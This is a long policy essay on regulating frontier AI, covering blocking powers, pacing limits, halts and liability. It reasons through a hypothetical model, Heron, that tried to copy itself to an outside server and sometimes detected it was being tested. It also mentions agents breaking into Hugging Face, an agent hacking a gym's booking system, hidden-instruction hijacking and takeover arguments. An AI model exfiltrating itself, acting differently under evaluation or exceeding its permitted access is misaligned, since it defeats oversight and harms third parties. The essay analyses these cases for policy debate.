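The argument starts from the claim that AI could do irreversible harm. Mass deaths are the obvious example, but a developer also can't recall a model once thieves have copied its weights, and may be unable to shut down a system that has escaped its control.

The next premise is that the threat of damages won't prevent such harm, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

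Developers' own caution isn't enough either, because a developer bears all the losses from a delay but only a small part of the harm from a disaster. Even if most companies were careful, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, according to Amodei (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Finally, somebody has to be able to recognise a dangerous system in advance. Critics attack this premise most, and the argument fails without it, because an authority that can't tell safe models from dangerous ones will only delay both.

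Even if all of this is true, the case for requiring permission depends on how likely the irreversible harm is. Suppose a six-month review costs $50 billion in delayed benefits, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $10 trillion. If the review always catches dangerous models, it is worth holding when the chance of disaster without it is above 0.5 per cent. If it catches only half of them, the chance has to be above 1 per cent. If the chance is one in 100,000, even a perfect review costs 500 times what it can be expected to save.

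Another reason to wait is that some mistakes can't be undone. A government that wrongly holds back a safe model can still allow its release six months later, but it can't take back a decision to let a catastrophic one through. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, goes further and calls the stakes of over-regulating "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating. Grace, who led the 2024 survey of AI researchers, treats this as obvious, but it is obvious only to someone who already thinks the danger is fairly likely.

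### A model with unclear test results

Suppose a developer has just trained a model called Heron. In 3 of 200 simulated tasks, it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Its written reasoning suggests that it sometimes detected that it was being tested, so nobody can be sure how it would behave in real use. An optimistic evaluator estimates a 0.1 per cent chance that Heron causes a catastrophe in its first year, and a pessimistic one estimates 2 per cent. Both expect $100 billion of benefits in that year and think a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion.

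Two bills would let the US government block a model like Heron: the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Amodei's November essay proposes limiting pace through a waiting period and capability thresholds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want a halt. The proposals differ greatly in who bears the burden of proof.

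| Proposal | Who has to prove what | If the evidence stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary must show an imminent catastrophic risk at a hearing | The Secretary can stop the model for up to 45 days, but needs adequate evidence to go on |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The model goes ahead |
| Waiting period | Nobody has to prove anything about safety | The developer waits 60 to 90 days, then uses the model |
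| Capability thresholds | The developer must show an agency that safety has kept up with capability | The model stays blocked |
| Halt | Developers must show that anyone knows how to build such systems safely | Nobody builds the model |

### A government power to block

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department each year, but not to get approval for any particular model. The Act's text, dated 22 July 2026, would instead license auditors, who would judge at least every six months whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It defines a risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it.

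Heron passes easily on the optimistic evaluator's estimate, which implies $10 billion of expected harm against $100 billion of benefits, but fails on the pessimistic estimate, which implies $200 billion of harm. An auditor who weighted the two estimates equally would get $105 billion, and Heron would narrowly fail. Heron would have passed if the pessimist had estimated 1.8 per cent instead of 2.

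A more basic weakness of the test is that it allows a larger chance of mass death when the promised benefit is larger. If Heron's developer could persuade the auditor to expect $250 billion of benefits, the model would pass even on the pessimist's estimate. The developer knows most about those benefits and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. The people exposed to the danger also may not be the ones who benefit. But a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably block every frontier model, so some comparison of benefits and risks is hard to avoid.

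If Heron fails the test, the auditor recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about them, and the auditor gives an opinion on the answer. The Act leaves the question of when corrections become compulsory to later regulations. Only the Secretary of Commerce can stop the model, by finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that could cover Heron already, since the risk exists today even if the harm never comes. But a cautious Secretary might want signs that the harm itself was close.

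The burden of proof shifts as the case proceeds. The Secretary can begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. If the danger seems too close to wait, the Secretary can do this without first hearing from the developer. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, also runs the hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

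The developer can then go to court, where a judge may overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought Heron was probably safe would still have to uphold a reasonable order against it. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in more than five times that each day, so executives would probably worry more about prison sentences of up to ten years.

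If the Secretary does nothing, Heron goes ahead. The Act therefore creates a power to stop models rather than a true licensing system, in which a developer would have to wait for approval. The difference matters most in an understaffed agency, where a file can sit unread for months.

Anthropic's draft would give the government less power to act on suspicion. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the government could block a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the Commerce Department would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures, but Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a court that a catastrophic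 risk was imminent, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Because Heron's two evaluators differ by a factor of twenty, the government would probably lose in court, and Heron would go ahead. Requiring a judge's agreement does protect a company from an official who acts out of panic or political spite.

In June, Amodei called for governments to be able to block dangerous systems, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*. In his November essay, six weeks after the leak, he went further than his company's draft and wrote that the government should be able to stop both releases and internal training that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined administrative process. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the essay, says this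 power and Amodei's capability thresholds together come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even if no catastrophe were imminent.

Any of these powers would require officials to judge evidence that divides experts. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Westover predicts that officials will have no firm standard to help them resist pressure to approve models, so companies will carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Regulators could also favour some companies over others without anyone being able to prove it.

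Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, accepts much of this but still supports a power to block. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a flawed public decision is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. This is a good reply when the alternative is leaving the decision to the company, but it doesn't solve the problem of proof. If nobody can show that a model like Heron is safe, an agency will either impose a halt by insisting on proof or accept less and approve models on trust.

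Delay also causes harm. Stopping Heron for 45 days would postpone about $12 billion of benefits. Most of them would still arrive later, but a patient who died in the meantime would lose everything the model might have offered. The FRONTIER Act limits this harm by setting deadlines and requiring the Secretary to lift an order once the danger has passed.

### Limits on pace

A limit on pace slows development without stopping it. Daniel Eth, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. The rocket engine stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Some of this already happens. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also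 warns that systems able to build their own successors might raise the risk of people losing control.

Amodei's fourth principle would limit the speed of this process. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the next one. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. If Heron finished training on 1 March, its developer couldn't use it to improve Heron's successor until 30 April at the earliest. This principle alone wouldn't stop the company from selling Heron to the public in the meantime.

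A fixed wait is attractive because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the test results. Officials only have to decide whether Heron is significantly more capable than earlier models, which is easier than deciding whether it is safe. But a dangerous model waits no longer than a harmless one. Unless the agency extends the wait, Heron's attempts to copy itself make no difference once the 60 days are over.

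Anthropic has begun a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it. Forecasters expect such waits to have modest effects. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months and 14 days by about one. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

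If the estimates are even roughly right, the wait would gain much less time than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would gain even less. Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" in such a close race, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In Lifland's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a company may lose its lead by waiting six weeks without slowing the field much.

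Amodei's fifth principle addresses the pace of the whole industry. In September he suggested that governments could either cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh reports that by November Amodei preferred the thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Heron's developer would presumably have to show that its safeguards had kept up, so the doubt about those three tasks would count against the company.

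Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work more slowly than expected. An agency could set its thresholds well short of the danger, but it would have to know roughly where the danger begins. Thieves could also steal companies' methods before any model reached a threshold. An agency could cap computing power without knowing where the danger begins. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on capabilities to 15 per cent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

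To keep Chinese developers from overtaking American ones that slow down, Amodei would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights better, and crack down on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal. Westover puts the American lead at several months and thinks that, for the same reason, it is larger than it looks. A lead of that size would allow a 60-day wait or perhaps a year-long cap, but not a slowdown of many years.

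### A halt

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares, its president, had already called for an international ban on work towards superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training gives a system drives that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence would pursue those drives at humanity's expense and win. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that here they can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and would have no chance to learn from the first failure of a system strong enough to do so. To enforce the ban, governments would monitor advanced chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to hold more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without supervision.

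Under that rule, nobody would have trained Heron, so there would be no test results. Good results wouldn't have helped its developer anyway, because Westover would keep an international ban in place until the field has a science of how to build powerful AI safely. A halt therefore counts all of the doubt against the people who want to build. It is barely a form of accountability in Bovens's sense, since a company that isn't allowed to act has nothing to explain.

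Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks this doubt is why slowing down is inadequate. He imagines driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the figure to 85 and wrote, "You need to stop the car!" The analogy is persuasive if a cliff is nearby and slowing down wouldn't help the driver see it. Amodei rejects the second condition because he expects researchers to use the extra time to learn from current models.

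The Hugging Face attack gives Amodei some support, because it was a serious failure that people survived and learned from. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that lessons from systems too weak to escape may not hold for a system that is able to. No experiment on today's models can settle this, so whether someone favors a halt depends heavily on how dangerous they already thought AI was.

Some opponents argue that a halt could be irreversible too. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment and that a pause would scare investors away. Humanity might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, has the milder worry that development would resume later in a worse position. Grace replies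 that people are unlikely to forget about a technology this valuable, and compares the fear to a burning man's refusal to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. Wolajacy also concedes that chips would keep improving without the investment boom, which weakens the claim that the loss would be permanent, because a later generation could start again more cheaply.

Enforcement is a harder problem. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presents domestic regulation as comparatively promising and says the hardest questions are international. A worldwide halt needs an authority that can find and inspect large data centres in every country, and governments could abuse that authority. Supporters of a halt can reply that frontier training still requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so inspectors would have something visible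 to look for. Looking for chips will help less if better methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer of them.

Under Lifland's plan, the United States would first pause AI research to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a shared slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

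## The view that developers should carry a lighter burden

Investors, free-market lawyers and some of President Trump's advisers think developers already face enough legal risk, and that more would deprive the public of useful products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, makes the fullest case for this view. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the firm argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development mostly alone.

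People who hold this view make four arguments, about users, small firms, open models and existing law. Someone can accept one and reject the rest.

### Blaming the user

a16z wants courts to treat AI much like a word processor, whose maker isn't sued when a kidnapper uses it to type a ransom note. Courts would presume that the user is liable for what a model produces at the user's request. A victim could overcome the presumption by showing that the developer was clearly at fault, for instance because it had designed the product for wrongdoing. a16z thinks prosecuting fraudsters will prevent more fraud than making every toolmaker write an assessment of how a fraudster might use its tool.

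The White House took a similar position in March 2026, advising against letting states hold developers liable when someone else uses a model to break the law (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). Solowey, in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, objects on the same grounds to the FAIRR Act, a bill that would weaken the requirement to prove an AI provider's state of mind when a user breaks securities law.

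A thief might get a chatbot to help write a program for breaking into office networks. The thief chose to commit the crime, and a developer that tried to rule out such help would have to refuse many honest people. Suppose a million people a year ask a model about computer break-ins, and 100 of them are criminals who would each do $10,000 of damage. A strict filter stops 90 of the criminals but also turns away 20,000 students and security staff, at an average cost of $100 each. The filter prevents $900,000 of damage but costs honest users $2 million, so the public is better off without it. If the developer had to pay for the criminals' damage, it might use the filter anyway, because it would bear all of that damage but only part of the cost to honest users.

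The filter becomes well worth having if there is also a 1 per cent chance that it stops one of the criminals from causing a $1 billion blackout, because it then prevents another $10 million of expected damage. Making the user liable does little good here, since hardly any criminal can pay $1 billion and a terrorist may not expect to survive. LawAI, a legal research organisation, has published a recommendation that Congress make developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

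Penalties for users have another weakness. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an online essay, argues that once enough people have a product, some will misuse it whatever the penalty, so only changing the product can prevent the harm. The essay's rule of thumb is that whoever can prevent a problem most cheaply should be liable for it. a16z accepts that general principle and agrees that developers are better placed than users to change a model's design, but argues that the changes would often be too broad, as with the filter.

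During the debate over California's SB 1047, Meta argued that many companies help build an AI product, so the original developer shouldn't necessarily be held responsible for what it does. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* accepts this when a user has retrained a model on their own computer. But nearly everyone uses AI through a website or app run by the company that made the model. That company can notice a customer repeatedly asking for attack programs and close the account, which the maker of a word processor can't do.

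It is much less clear that the user is at fault when an agent does damage nobody asked for. The Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system had asked it for a place in a fitness class, and a presumption of user liability could make him the first person to pay. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who later worked for the White House, questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear losses they could not have foreseen. Such losses could arise, for example, when somebody hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads.

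The attack on Hugging Face involved no outside user. OpenAI chose the test and ran the agents, so anyone who blames the user has to blame OpenAI. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the attack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and said the administration would not give AI companies a liability shield.

Many cases will fall between the thief and the rogue agent. Tran discusses a lawsuit over a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The family argued that the company had designed a defective product, and in 2025 a judge let such claims go ahead. Tran expects later cases to be harder, because the user and the chatbot's design both shape a long conversation.

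For agents, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes a compromise that would keep negligence as the main standard. But if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional injury, the victim could go before a jury without first showing which precaution the developer had missed. This seems fair, because the victim of a rogue agent knows what it did but rarely knows how its developer trained or supervised it. A Rhode Island bill would go further, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains, because even a careful developer could be liable to non-users if its model did something that would count as negligent or intentional wrongdoing in a human.

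### Costs that small firms can't absorb

To obey a safety law, a company may have to pay lawyers, testers and auditors before it has sold anything. If this costs $3 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.015 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with $5 million spends 60 per cent. The start-up may give up or sell itself to the larger company, even if its model is harmless.

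David Sacks raised this objection on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei called for binding law. Sacks was the White House adviser on AI until March and now chairs the President's council on science and technology. He was attacking a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks has also praised small, specialised models as a source of competition, because they can be cheaper and faster than the big companies' products. (Whether the big companies want rules for that reason is a separate question.)

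In October Sacks had made the same complaint about the bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He thought some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is to which companies the bill would cover, and other laws and bills set that boundary differently. The table uses the example of a start-up with $5 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

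| Law or bill | Main test | Is the start-up covered? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | No |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | No |
| Future of Life Institute's liability bill | More than 10²⁶ operations, unless a state picks another figure | No |
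| EU's AI Act | All general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 10²⁵ operations | Apparently |

Sacks has a fair point about Anthropic's draft, but a firm large enough to fall under the main duties of California's SB 53 could afford to comply. Those duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and $3 million of costs would be 0.6 per cent of that.

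Sacks's word "eventually" matters because computing gets cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a training run that costs $10 million today will cost $1.25 million in six years, and many more companies will cross a fixed computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recount that critics raised this objection to SB 1047 and that its drafters added the $100 million test in response. Computing thresholds can also miss models that matter. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding in 2024 but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover.

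Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies instead of models, and choose the companies by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A new company could raise $2 billion from investors and train a frontier model without earning anything. It would escape most of the duties in California's SB 53, which depend on revenue, but a spending test would cover it.

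A firm that adapts somebody else's model might use very little computing itself but start from a model that took an enormous amount. If a law added the two together, a ten-person company could count as a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines normally treat the firm as a new model's provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original computing. California counts the original training as well as the fine-tuning, but its revenue test protects small firms from most of the burden. Lawmakers can answer Sacks's objection with a few lines of drafting and still keep rules for the largest companies.

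### Models that anyone can alter

A developer loses control of an open-weight model once it publishes the weights, because other companies can then train the model further on their own computers. In July 2026 David Sacks said that two American companies, the coding company Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines, had each trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, further on their own data (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Sacks was arguing against labelling such models as stolen intellectual property, but his example also supports the case against holding developers liable. If Cursor's version caused harm, Kimi's developer would have to pay for damage done by a product it had never tested.

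a16z argues that a presumption of user liability would let developers go on publishing their models, which rules like the Future of Life Institute's would discourage.

The publisher controls a model until it releases it, so it can fairly be held responsible for what it could have discovered by then. Suppose a publisher releases a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent once someone removes its refusals, which the publisher knows takes an afternoon. The publisher supplied the dangerous ability and could have discovered it by testing. If a customer instead trains a harmless model on a private collection of chemistry papers, the customer supplied the ability, and no test before release would have revealed it. A law could hold the publisher liable only in the first case.

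LawAI's recommendations include duties to test for abilities that people could misuse and to build safeguards that users can't easily remove. An open-weight developer can run the tests, but the safeguards are much harder to build because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove them. A strict safeguard duty might therefore amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models.

A company that publishes a model has a good defence if an equally capable one is already free to download, since the new model adds little to what a terrorist can do. But the first company to publish a model with a new dangerous ability can't use this defence, and nobody can undo that release.

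### Lawsuits in place of rules

Some opponents of new rules think existing law is enough. Negligence law already applies to every company, and a Lawfare analysis concludes that frontier developers therefore have "considerable liability exposure" without any new statute. a16z adds that the laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection apply equally to people who use AI. Courts are now testing how far existing law reaches. De Vynck reports in *Who takes responsibility for AI?* that people have filed many lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves or advised them on crimes.

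But opponents of new rules disagree about whether the courts are ready for AI cases. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, wants to keep states from writing their own AI liability rules. According to a reply published by LawAI, he also thinks norms for AI are too new for existing tort law to work well and that judges lack the necessary expertise. If he is right, existing law is not enough, and someone still has to write better rules.

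In September 2026 Sacks argued that liability should replace regulation. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir and has invested in Anthropic, took the same side, warning that safety rules could leave a few companies in control (*AI Safety or Market Control?*, Open Magazine, 2026).

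Sacks's worry about approvals has some basis in American law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over its safety. An AI company with a federal licence might try the same defence. Congress could prevent this by stating in the licensing law that approval doesn't protect a company from lawsuits.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that developers should be liable but argues that this is not a reason to reject regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) points to aviation, where the government regulates aircraft and crash victims can still sue. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who notes that cars, drugs and financial services also combine government standards, checks, incident reporting and liability.

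The comparison with aviation shows that a country can have both regulation and liability. It is weaker evidence that regulators would oversee AI well, because aircraft inspectors rely on well-understood physics and decades of crash investigations, and nobody has anything similar for frontier models. Marcus also goes too far when he calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation, since people can already bring negligence claims. His best reason for wanting both is speed. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Josh Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue, and Marcus answered that lawsuits would be too slow to deal with many of the problems. When Hawley asked whether he thought they would be slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways they would, and added that litigation can take a decade or more.

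Constantin compares Sacks's position with the European Union's new product liability rules. But companies in Europe must also obey the AI Act, so Europe is a better example for Marcus's position than for Sacks's. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) criticised the Act while it was being negotiated and wanted lawmakers to take liability more seriously.

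Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law, gives another reason not to rely on it alone. A developer that looks for dangers in its own model creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use against it, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason not to look. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these dangers. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or neutral experts it trusts, must make sure developers investigate.

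Sacks's argument is also hard to reconcile with a16z's. Lawsuits can replace regulation only if companies fear them, but a16z wants to presume that users are at fault, limit damages and consider leaving some claims to government lawyers. Lawsuits have fixed costs too, and a16z itself warns that legal risk could create a "liability cartel" of firms rich enough to survive in court. A start-up that spends $3 million defending itself is no better off than one that spends the same amount on an audit. Anyone who wants liability to replace regulation has to accept that it will sometimes be expensive for developers.

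### Limits on liability in return for a standard

Some proposals would give developers a safe harbour, which is protection from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced an unusually generous one, SB 3444, on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI supported it. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also satisfy the conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by entering a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

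Quartz (2026) reports that critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, and a criminal's use of AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

Under SB 3444, a developer could face an ordinary negligence claim if its carelessness killed 20 people, but not if it killed 200. The Future of Life Institute's bill also uses a threshold of 100 deaths, but as the point where strict liability begins. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose in a catastrophe, and SB 3444 would remove most of the remaining incentive to prevent one.

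OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis reports that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plans, and that Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, noted that the law on highly dangerous activities usually ignores the defendant's state of mind, but under the bill victims would have to prove intent or recklessness.

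The bill went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media on 18 February, and PPC Land (2026) reported that the committee had until 24 April to act. Experts told Munis the bill was unlikely to pass. In July Illinois enacted SB 315, with its yearly audits. OpenAI had told Munis in April that it would keep working with states and hoped their laws would shape a national framework.

a16z proposes caps on damages and a deadline for claims, counted from a product's release. It cites two American laws as models, but both gave the public something in return. The vaccine injury programme limits lawsuits against manufacturers, and it also pays injured people from a tax on vaccines without making them prove carelessness. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 blocks most lawsuits over small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old, and it applies only to aircraft that the Federal Aviation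 Administration has certified. A comparable deal for AI would need a compensation fund or an official approval process, and a16z's guide proposes neither.

Another a16z idea is easier to defend. Developers that promptly reported a model's failure to a federal agency would get legal protection for the report, as companies do when they report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Lawmakers could write the protection so that victims could still sue over the failure itself, using other evidence. This would partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that companies avoid finding out about dangers, and it would do little to limit the claims of anyone who gets hurt.

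### Whether liability reduces innovation

In an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) also published, Ball argues that America's most innovative industries have often had limited liability. His examples include COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers, social media and most software. These examples are suggestive but don't show that limited liability caused the innovation. Vaccines also need government authorisation, and rocket companies need a federal licence and usually have to insure against damage to bystanders.

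The columnist Andy Kessler prefers liability to regulation because he thinks liability works better. In *The Real AI Fear*, Kessler (2026) notes that BMW and Mercedes got approval in Germany for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, then paused the rollout in 2026. The companies blamed costs, but Kessler is convinced that they feared having to pay for crashes. If so, the example also supports a16z's position, because liability kept a regulator-approved product off the road. Whether that was good depends on how safe the cars were.

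In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers facing different liability costs. At average costs, liability increased spending on product research, relative to sales, by about 15 per cent, while very high costs reduced it. Expecting some claims gives a company a reason to design a safer product, but it may abandon the product if the claims could be ruinous. This supports moderate liability, though a comparison between companies can't fully separate the effect of liability from other differences between them.

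The best evidence for a16z's view comes from medical implants. Around 1990, a company that made jaw implants went bankrupt after many of them failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won most of the cases but stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suppliers became targets of lawsuits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patents on the materials did not fall significantly, so the damage was to the businesses that depended on the suppliers.

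An AI developer is in DuPont's position when a start-up builds a medical product on its model. If hospitals account for 1 per cent of the developer's revenue but most of its legal risk, it may refuse to serve them, and patients would lose products that might have helped them. Withdrawal is a smaller risk for coding agents, because a company is unlikely to abandon its main business. We also can't tell from a count of patents how many of the missing implants would have been safe.

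In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits but left the makers of implants liable. A similar law for AI would suit a developer whose customer had caused the harm by building a bad product. But it would not suit a developer whose own agent had broken into another company, because an agent, unlike an implant material such as Teflon, can act by itself.

Disclosure rules have a much shorter record. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Amodei says frontier AI progress sped up drastically that summer, so the law has not stopped the largest companies. But it exempts small companies from most of its requirements, so this is little evidence of how it affects the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect.

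## Whether the companies' warnings serve the companies

David Sacks thinks Anthropic asks for safety rules because they would hold back its competitors. In October 2025, he responded to a post by Jack Clark by saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture again after Amodei called for binding law on 30 November 2026.

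Other critics suspect the warnings are meant as advertising, and still others suspect they are meant to draw attention away from the harm AI already does. These accusations partly conflict, and each needs its own evidence.

### Advertising, capture and distraction

A warning that a product is dangerous can also advertise it, because the warning implies that the product is powerful. Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*.

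Quanta Magazine (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In the system card, a document about the model's training and failures, OpenAI described how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve an online test meant to keep robots out. OpenAI didn't mention the prompts and other help people had given the model, so when writers retold the story, GPT-4 sounded more cunning than it was. Quanta Magazine adds that companies publish system cards voluntarily, so nobody forces them to sound alarming. That was true of GPT-4's card, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish something similar.

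Critics of a technology can also advertise it by accident. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) applies the idea to software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma objects that the software doesn't work. A ban on using it at protests would leave employers free to reject job applicants because of its mistakes, and the senator's fear would help the makers sell it.

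This objection is much weaker against frontier models, because AI agents have actually broken into Hugging Face. But it is a good reason to check, for every warning, whether outsiders have seen the model do what the company describes.

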